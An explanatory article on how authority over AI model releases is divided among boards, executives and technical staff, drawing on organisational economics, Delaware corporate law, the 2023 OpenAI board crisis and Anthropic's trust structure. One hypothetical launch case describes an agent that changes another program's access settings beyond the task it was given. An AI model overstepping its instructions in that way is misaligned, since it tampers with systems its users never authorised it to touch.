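# How AI developers divide authority among boards, executives and technical staff

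## Decision rights and the people who hold them

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, divide authority over those models among directors, executives and technical staff. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and bears final legal responsibility for the company. Executives set the company's plans, allocate its computing power and decide when a product goes on sale. Technical staff are the researchers, engineers and safety evaluators below executive rank, who build and test the models and are often the first to see a fault. Because a capable model can do serious harm through misuse or unintended behaviour, people inside and outside these companies disagree about who should be able to withhold one from release. Much of the disagreement concerns whether the staff who test a model should be able to block its release or refuse to work on it.

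A decision right is the recognised power to settle a particular question for the organisation, such as whether a model goes on sale this month. Companies seldom give one person full authority over such a question.

### How a company divides a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), a widely cited economics paper, breaks a decision into four steps. Initiation means proposing something, ratification means choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation means carrying out the ratified proposals, and monitoring means measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly. For example, a research lead might propose a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The chief executive might then approve it and engineers carry it out, after which the board judges the executives by the result. A safety evaluator who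 tests a finished model supplies evidence to whoever ratifies the release, but this is not monitoring in the paper's sense because it doesn't measure people's performance.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that large organisations give management and control of the same decision to different people because managers mostly spend other people's money. If a project fails, the loss falls on the shareholders, who are entitled only to what remains after the company has paid everyone else. A manager who proposed a project, approved it, ran it and judged the outcome could benefit at their expense. Contracts cannot rule this out because they are costly to write and enforce, so a second person has to approve the project and judge the outcome.

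Fama and Jensen argue against letting that second person do everything, because much useful knowledge is detailed and hard to pass on. In what they call a complex organisation, people at every level hold some of this knowledge, and the company does best to let those who know a subject make the proposals and do the work. A research university may be small and still complex, because its knowledge is spread among faculty and administrators. An AI developer looks much the same, since the people who trained and probed a model hold a good deal of what anyone knows about it.

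A drawback of this arrangement is that the person who ratifies a proposal usually knows less than the person who makes it. Fama and Jensen therefore expect control to spread downwards as well. Managers at each level ratify proposals from the level below, colleagues learn about one another with little effort, and a working board seeks out what lower-level managers know about the top ones. The theory allows people other than executives to ratify decisions. It offers some support for giving approval rights to evaluators who understand a model, but much less for giving them to the team that built it, because that team would be approving its own proposal.

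Fama and Jensen's argument is of limited use for AI because it covers only how shareholders protect themselves. If a model harms other people but the shareholders lose no money, a ratifier whose role is to protect the shareholders' money has no particular reason to prevent the harm.

### Directors, officers and employees

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where state law sets the default division of roles. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. A company's charter may instead give the board's powers to others. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee made up only of directors.

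Senior executives are legally called "officers", and their duties come from the company's bylaws or a board resolution. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers as well as directors owe a duty of oversight, and observed that few boards manage their companies themselves. Officers run the business from day to day and report upwards. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's official website, lists the long-term business plan and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's own decisions. Investors often want closer control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that venture capital firms that fund a start-up usually take seats on its board and use them to influence budgets, pay and the choice of senior management.

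Delaware courts rarely ask whether a business decision was good. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, and they acted with care and in good faith, a judge will not second-guess them even if the decision turns out badly. The law therefore determines who can decide on a launch but provides little guidance on whether to launch.

Employees have no decision rights under these rules. Their default duty is to follow instructions. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the Labor Code's *Section 2856* (2025) requires employees to substantially comply with their employer's directions unless doing so is impossible or unlawful, or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. It makes no exception for an engineer who considers a launch dangerous but lawful. Delaware law does give employees a role as sources of information, because it protects directors who rely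 in good faith on an employee's report about a matter within that employee's competence.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. These directors may therefore accept a lower return for the sake of safety, whereas directors of a conventional company may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so serves the stockholders.

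The Court of Chancery first applied the rule to a sale of control in July 2026. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case, in which stockholders of a student lender complained that a rescue financing had diluted them at too low a price. The court held that the directors had no duty to get the best price. The statute protects any informed and disinterested balancing decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, so it might protect a board that launched a doubtful model as easily as one that held it back. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance, though in a listed company a holding worth $2 million is enough if that is less. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form changes what directors may weigh but gives technical staff no new decision rights.

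### The decisions at stake

Six decisions do most to determine what an AI developer builds and what it lets out:

- the compute budget, meaning how much processor time each team and project receives;
- hiring and team structure, including how many people work on safety and to whom they report;
- starting or pausing a training run;
- internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release;
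- public release;
- changes to the safety framework, the developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and who decides about them.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) distinguishes "direction-setting", or choosing research questions and experiments, from "authorization", or approving internal deployment and external release. Different people may hold each kind of authority. The paper says senior personnel, such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety and security committees, now make such decisions, and warns that companies may soon delegate some of them to AI agents.

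A safety framework can name who holds a decision right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination" on whether a model was likely to reach a dangerous level of capability. They also decided deployment questions. In Fama and Jensen's terms, that clause gave them the right of ratification. The staff who wrote the capability report took part in the process but had no vote.

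### Powers over a decision and powers over the work

Someone who does not hold a decision right may still have a recognised part in the decision. From weakest to strongest, the forms are:

- advice: a person or group assesses the risk and recommends, and the decider may ignore the recommendation;
- consultation: the decider must hear a named party first, and may then do as he likes;
- required approval: a named party must say yes before the work may proceed;
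- veto: a party can block the decision, and its proposer cannot override the block alone.

A veto is stronger than a required approval, though the difference is easy to miss. A policy may require an evaluator's signature but also let the chief executive waive it or ask someone else to sign. If the evaluator holds a veto, the chief executive can do neither, and must persuade the evaluator or go to someone with authority over them both.

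The larger gap is between consulting someone and requiring their approval. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every developer to state who inside it can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, and does not count the power to recommend a stop or request a delay. Its model is the poll before a rocket launch, in which each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. It also asks which named person or body is accountable for approval, since a veto alone does not give its holder the power to order a release or make her accountable for the releases she allows.

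Three other powers affect the work without changing who makes decisions about it. Stop-work authority lets a person halt an activity immediately until someone with authority reviews it. A right of refusal protects a worker who declines a task, though the company may give the task to a colleague. Employees can also resign without anyone's permission. ALFA International's *California 2024 LE Compendium* (2024) explains that California employment without a fixed term is "at will", so either side may end it at any time, with or without cause. The same rule lets a company dismiss an employee for refusing an instruction, unless another law or a contract protects her.

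Employees seldom change a decision by resigning individually, but they can if nearly all of them threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back within days, with a reconstituted board, although the staff had no decision right over the appointment of a chief executive.

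### A launch with a week to go

A hypothetical case shows these powers together. A developer plans to launch a new model in seven days. The model is an agent that carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. In one test, an evaluator asks it to fix a fault in a single program, and in several attempts it also changes the access settings of another program that nobody had mentioned. The model may be exceeding its instructions, or it may equally have mistaken the second program for part of the job because the test was badly designed. A proper retest, with new tasks and many more attempts, would take three weeks and need processors that another team has booked.

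Waiting for the result would delay the launch by at least two weeks. Customers have planned around the date, a competitor may launch first, and the alarm may be false. But if the company launches without waiting and the fault is real, it will have sold an agent that tampers with its customers' systems. A sensible person could choose either option. The table lists the rights each group would need to get its way.

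| Group | To order the retest before launch | To pay for it | To prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The right to set the release date, or to instruct the chief executive to move it | Approval of any spending beyond the chief executive's own limit | The right to confirm the date, or to turn down the extra money |
| Executives | The release decision, which the board has delegated to them | Control of the compute budget and of who works on what | The same rights, used to keep the date and leave the processors with the other team |
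| Technical staff | Required approval over release, or a veto if the chief executive might press on | A reserve of compute and working time that no one else can reassign | Control of the test programme, including the right to declare the first result sufficient |

Directors have the board's rights by default, and the board delegates rights to executives. Technical staff would need someone to grant them rights. Without that, they can only propose the retest and, if asked, carry it out, which in Fama and Jensen's scheme is decision management without decision control.

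The power to order the test also does little without a say over the release date. The chief executive could agree to the retest, find the processors and launch on schedule anyway, and the public would have the model for two weeks before the result came in. A protected compute budget would not prevent this, because it would give the evaluator no power over release.

If the evaluator has only an advisory role, she can write a memo, but the launch doesn't have to wait. If she has a right to be consulted, someone must meet with her first. If the release needs her approval, it can't go ahead until she gives it, unless the policy lets the chief executive waive that requirement. If she holds a veto, he must convince her or take the matter to the board. Stop-work authority would let her halt the preparations immediately, but a reviewer could restart them the next morning. An engineer with a right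 of refusal could decline to switch the model on for customers without fear for his job, but a colleague could still do it.

Postponing the public release would not stop the company from using the model internally. Its engineers may already be using it on company systems, where an agent that alters access settings could do damage during the three weeks of testing. The person who can delay the launch may not have the authority to stop this internal use. If the safety framework requires a retest after a result like this one, an executive who wants to keep the launch date has a reason to seek an amendment, and the outcome then depends on who can change the framework.

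## Formal authority and real authority

In the launch case, the board has formal authority, meaning the right to decide under law, charter, contract or policy, so it can postpone the release. But if no director can judge the test results and the chief executive recommends launching on time, the board will probably agree. The chief executive then has real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome.

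In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) attribute the gap between formal and real authority to differences in knowledge. They observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will not do so if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

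### The model step by step

The model has a principal, who holds the formal right to decide, and an agent who works for her. A board and its management are one of the pairs Aghion and Tirole have in mind. The company can carry out one project or none, and at first all the possible projects look alike to both sides. Events then run in this order:

1. The board and management each spend effort on finding out what the projects would bring. Each side ends up knowing either everything or nothing.
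2. Management tells the board as much as it chooses to. If it knows the projects, it recommends its own favourite.
3. The board chooses. If it knows the projects, it picks its own favourite, whatever management proposed. If only management knows, the board accepts the proposal. If neither side knows, nothing goes ahead, because a blind choice could turn out very badly.

The expected payoffs are:

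Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Management: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

The symbols mean the following:

- B is the profit the board gets from its own favourite project, and b is the private benefit management gets from its own favourite, such as better career prospects or less work;
- E is the probability that the board learns what the projects would bring, and e is the same probability for management;
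- α is the fraction of B that the board can expect if management's favourite goes ahead, and β is the fraction of b that management can expect if the board's favourite does (both are above 0, and 1 means full agreement);
- gP(E) and gA(e) are the costs of learning to the board and to management, which rise ever more steeply as the probability approaches 1.

Suppose the board knows enough to judge 20% of the time and management 90%. The board decides for itself in 20% of cases and depends on management in the other 80%. Management has a proposal nine times out of ten, so the board accepts management's choice in 72% of all cases. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If B is 100 and α is 0.5, the board can expect 20 from its own choices and 36 from management's, for a total of 56 before subtracting the effort of learning.

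The formal right to decide matters only when both sides know the projects, which here happens in 18% of cases. If the board permanently gave management that right, the board's payoff would become eαB + (1 − e)EB − gP(E), and management's would become eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gA(e). If each side were still as likely to know the projects, the board could expect 47 instead of 56, because management would also choose the project in that 18% of cases.

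### More learning, overload and diverging interests

A board that learns more will overrule more of management's proposals, which gives management less reason to learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, E is the probability that the board is informed and b is management's benefit from getting its preferred project. Management adds effort until (1 − E)b, its gain from a little more knowledge, equals the extra cost. As E rises, that gain shrinks, so management invests less in knowledge that the board may never let it use.

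The table gives the board's expected profit, before the cost of learning, when B is 100. The third row assumes management's cost rises with the square of its effort, so e is proportional to 1 − E. The 98% in the last row is only an illustration.

| Case | Board decides on its own knowledge | Board accepts management's proposal | Nobody knows enough | Profit if α = 0.5 | Profit if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
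| Starting point (E = 20%, e = 90%) | 20% | 72% | 8% | 56.0 | 77.6 |
| Board learns more, management works as before (E = 50%, e = 90%) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 72.5 | 86.0 |
| Board learns more, management eases off (E = 50%, e = 56%) | 50% | 28% | 22% | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Overloaded board, management works as before (E = 5%, e = 90%) | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% | 47.8 | 73.4 |
| Overloaded board, management works harder (E = 5%, e = 98%) | 5% | 93% | 2% | 51.6 | 79.5 |

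When α is 0.5, the board gains from learning more, even though managers then put in less effort. When α is 0.8, learning more leaves the board worse off because it discourages managers whose proposals were nearly as good as its own. Overload, where the board has too many matters to look into any of them properly, hurts a board whose managers want something different but may help one whose managers want almost the same thing.

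If interests diverge further and α falls to 0.2, the board's expected profit at the starting rates drops to 34.4, but the board still accepts management's proposal in 72% of cases. The lower profit gives the board a reason to investigate more, and management's real authority weakens only when the board does so.

Management can also choose how much to help the board learn. It gains from a better-informed board only if β is greater than e, so managers who know the projects 90% of the time would volunteer information only if the board's preferred project gave them more than 90% of what they could get from their own. Urgency also helps management, because when a project will pay only for a short time, the board investigates less thoroughly and is more likely to approve it without investigating at all. A launch date a week away has much the same effect.

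Some of these results depend on assumptions that may not hold for a dangerous AI model. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, an ignorant board accepts proposals blindly because management's favourite project always brings it some profit. If one of the possible projects would be a disaster, they note, the board can withhold approval until management produces evidence that rules that project out, provided that the board can verify the evidence. The discouragement effect concerns the search for good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checking for misconduct that both sides recognise in advance, such as embezzlement, where closer scrutiny improves behaviour. A board that checks whether executives followed the safety framework should therefore not expect the checks to make them lose interest in their work.

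Real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a board overrules its managers misses the proposals that managers never made because they expected the board to refuse.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

While Aghion and Tirole focus on what each side finds out for itself, Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, focus on how hard it is to pass knowledge on. They call knowledge "general" if it is easy to transfer, like prices and quantities, and "specific" if it is hard to transfer, like the quirks of a particular machine. Most scientific expertise is also specific, because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it, and buying a physics book does not give the buyer that understanding.

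An evaluator can send the board a model's failure rate in a minute, but her sense of whether the test was badly designed is harder to convey. It may come from weeks of watching the model, and a director would need much of the same background to weigh it. Jensen and Meckling add that hindsight makes passing on knowledge look easier than it is. After a failure, people often find that someone could easily have passed on the critical fact. But nobody knew beforehand which fact would be critical, so the only safe course would have been to pass on a great deal of knowledge that no one would ever use.

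A company can bring knowledge and decisions together by moving the knowledge to the person who decides, through reports and training, or by moving the decision to the people who know. Each step down the hierarchy reduces bad decisions caused by poor information. It also raises the cost of conflicting aims, because people lower down may pursue their own interests and the company must spend money to control them. The best level for a decision is the one at which moving it another step down would add as much cost from conflicting aims as it would save through better information.

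Better technology can shift decisions to headquarters or to local managers. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used detailed, up-to-date store data to direct its shops from headquarters. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who then chose stock to suit local tastes.

Senior executives can hold specific knowledge too. The evaluators know most about the test, but the chief executive may know most about customers and competitors, and a launch decision needs both kinds of knowledge. Jensen and Meckling consider cases like this, where widely separated people hold the necessary knowledge, among the hardest. Their scheme has the same gap as Fama and Jensen's because it measures success by the organisation's own objective. Under it, an evaluator who gives more weight than the chief executive to harm outside the company is therefore a cost.

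### Power that rests on being hard to replace

Subordinates can also prevail for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as bargaining power or an organisation's wish to keep key people, which Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote. Their basic model leaves out resignation because the superior's decision never makes the subordinate worse off than if nothing had happened, but they point out that quitting becomes relevant once that decision could hurt the subordinate badly.

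A board may defer because it lacks information or because it fears that staff will leave. Better briefings would solve the first problem, but a board that fears departures may know all the facts, believe its own choice is right and still give way. To stop deferring, that board would need to find replacements or persuade the staff to stay.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show both formal and real authority. A nonprofit controlled the business at the time, and *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes its board as the final authority. The board's six members included chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company.

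On 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board said in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board and concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion.

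The directors had formal authority, but their knowledge was uneven. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a 2026 trial in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the organization's charitable purpose. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

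The directors knew more about Altman's conduct because Sutskever and Murati, who worked with him every day, had told them. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He had set them out in a 52-page document, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station that carried news of the trial. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an unsigned summary of the trial evidence, reports Toner's testimony that Murati had also supplied documentation.

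OpenAI's board misjudged how others would react when it dismissed Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and found, according to OpenAI's published summary, that the directors expected it to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. According to press reports cited by Fan and Nguyen, pressure from investors and employees had led the board to want Altman and Brockman back by 18 November. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the leadership changes, recounts that Murati also pressed for their return. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

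On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. The staff letter followed the same day, and by Fan and Nguyen's figures about 96% of the company signed it. The exact share is uncertain, because the unsigned trial summary gives more than 750 signatories, more than Fan and Nguyen count in the whole staff. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. Murati also signed, so the letter was not purely a revolt of staff against executives.

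OpenAI announced an agreement late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo took over. The old board still had the legal power to keep Altman out, and no court or shareholder vote had overruled it, but it agreed to take him back. Sutskever, who had helped to remove him, voted for his return.

### Why the board acted

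The directors said they removed Altman because they could no longer trust what he told them. Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, with no single decisive act. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and read more than 30,000 documents, also found a breakdown in trust, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

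Others saw a dispute over OpenAI's direction. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who said that Altman and Brockman favoured commercial growth while Sutskever and his allies favoured the nonprofit mission. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development did not lead to Altman's removal. This finding is direct evidence against that account, but OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The new board released only a summary, and it had good reason to want the matter closed.

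The two accounts also overlap. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities. Directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, even if no particular product worries them.

Altman disputed the board's account. Quartz (2026) reports that he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", said the board had offered little justification, and testified that he was completely trustworthy. The trial did not settle who was right. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) still describes the precise dynamics as contested. A loss of trust is still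 the best-supported explanation, because the board gave it at the time and both the review and later testimony agree with it.

### Why the dismissal did not last

One explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that it acted hastily, gave no notice to the people most affected, did not investigate fully and did not let Altman answer its concerns. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a press report on the trial, says that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of the alleged lack of candour. On this view, the board had a case but did not explain it, so staff who might have accepted the decision had no reason to.

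McDonnell and Rozenshtein put more weight on OpenAI's position among for-profit competitors. They argue that many of OpenAI's top researchers and engineers would have followed Altman if he had stayed at Microsoft. A nonprofit board could ignore investors' demands for profit but could not stop its workforce from taking jobs elsewhere. Microsoft's offer mattered because it gave the signatories somewhere to go together if they quit.

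Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement that resembles the board's position. A principal lets the agent act without prior approval but can take the authority back later, as a legislature can when it impeaches a president. Taking it back is highly disruptive, so she should do so only when the stakes outweigh the disruption. OpenAI's directors knew something about the stakes but badly underestimated the disruption. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, can still remove every director of the operating company, but having that power does not make using it less disruptive.

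The board's ignorance of its own company and the staff's power to leave both mattered, at different stages. The first helps explain why the board misread the reaction. Once nearly everyone had threatened to leave, more facts about Altman would have helped only if they changed the staff's minds. No one can know whether a full explanation on the first day would have done that, because the board never gave one. An explanation alone might not have been enough, since Brockman and, reportedly, senior researchers were leaving within hours, and Microsoft was ready to hire the rest by the third day.

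Fan and Nguyen report that the staff signatories who prevailed at OpenAI rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast without considering safety. The evaluator in the launch case has specific knowledge that the board lacks, but she doesn't have the signatories' kind of power because the company could probably manage without her.

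## What boards can decide and what they can know

The board can delay the launch over the evaluator's doubts only if the directors hear about them and have the power to act. Three board powers matter here: appointing and removing the chief executive, approving or halting a particular action, and obtaining information. A board can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 even though they knew little about the company's products.

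Dismissal is also a clumsy way to settle whether one model needs three more weeks of testing. A power to halt the release is better suited to that decision, but directors will use it only if someone tells them the release is in doubt.

### The legal duty to stay informed

Delaware law requires directors to try to find out whether their company is obeying the law. The Court of Chancery set out this duty in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the alleged misconduct. When it approved a settlement, the court explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings such problems to their attention.

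Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either failure counts as disloyalty. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and usually do, but not for disloyalty.

Shareholders almost always lost such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed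 food-safety regulations and that managers briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that neither amounted to a board-level system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) followed two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. They also alleged that, after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors go ahead. The parties then settled, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million.

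In both cases the court had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and neither found that the directors had breached their duty. The decisions show the minimum a board must attempt. They don't require directors to be technical experts, approve each product or take the safest course. If the evaluator's result reaches the board in a proper report, and the directors discuss it and launch anyway, they have probably met the duty.

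The duty also has little to do with lawful risks. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring lawbreaking. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed federal safety rules, whereas AI developers have had few such rules.

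California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, may narrow the difference. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company faces penalties under SB 53 if it violates its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with that law and European rules. A board with no way to learn whether the company follows the framework might resemble Blue Bell's. It is still unclear how a Delaware court would treat an AI developer.

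Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it harms the company. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a nonprofit and has no shareholders. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She can therefore enforce the Foundation's duties on behalf of people outside the company, but whether she does is up to her.

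### Who appoints the directors

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware statement lists mostly the same ones.

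Only the Foundation's board can appoint the operating company's directors, and it can also remove them. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell material assets, or to create new shares whose holders can vote for directors. The Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its right to appoint directors.

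This puts one board above another, but the two boards have nearly the same members. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both would be supervising themselves. Both attorneys general therefore required a second Foundation-only director within a year, by late October 2026, and the group found that OpenAI had not yet named one. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that same month, but this would meet the condition only if he sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's.

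Anthropic divides the choice of directors between an outside trust and its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares:

- The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, but generally gives it no vote on other matters.
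- The Class F share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Neither share brings its holder any profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, have two votes between them. Anthropic's revised prospectus, filed on 2 November, kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

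The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to rely on directors willing to dismiss him, or replace the ones it had elected. If the three directors elected by the founders' votes supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him to form a simple majority of the seven-member board.

Empty seats make that harder. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post about the arrangements before the share sale, reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. The chief executive could also break ties, so on paper a three-to-three split among directors would have left the decision with him.

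Still, the trust has gained power since it began. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the trust elected one of five directors at first and a majority later. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. A board with a trust-elected majority could now legally dismiss the chief executive, but it might not be able to make the dismissal last.

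The trustees elect their own successors, so their outlook may matter as much as their powers. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined in October 2026. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also argues that the founders could overrule it by acting with the employees, who are to receive their own voting shares.

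Outside shareholders have little power to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, an opinion article for Fortune, that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before it can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and must keep that share throughout the case. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so such a stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement separately.

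### Who can hold back a release

At OpenAI, this power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. Under the California memorandum, the SSC oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. A contract with the company is to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions in this area. The SSC can also order measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

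That last provision would help the evaluator. Suppose her company's safety framework has thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but none for an agent that changes access settings without being asked to. An executive could truthfully report that the framework allows the launch, but a committee with the SSC's powers could still insist on the retest.

The SSC's power amounts to a veto, since the chief executive can't override it alone. But the Foundation's board granted the SSC this authority in a written consent of September 2024 and may change it after notifying the California attorney general. Altman has one vote on that board.

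The attorneys general also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the directors may not balance it against shareholders' financial interests as they usually would. In the launch case, a director could not count lost sales as a reason to skip the retest. He might still argue that launching quickly serves the mission, perhaps because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead.

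The rule also does little about a launch that executives approve without taking it to the board, because it covers only what directors consider. Its scope is unclear as well, since OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain points out that this also leaves the extent of the SSC's approval right unclear.

In May 2026, Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in *Musk v. Altman* about the committee's record. In the transcript passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back.

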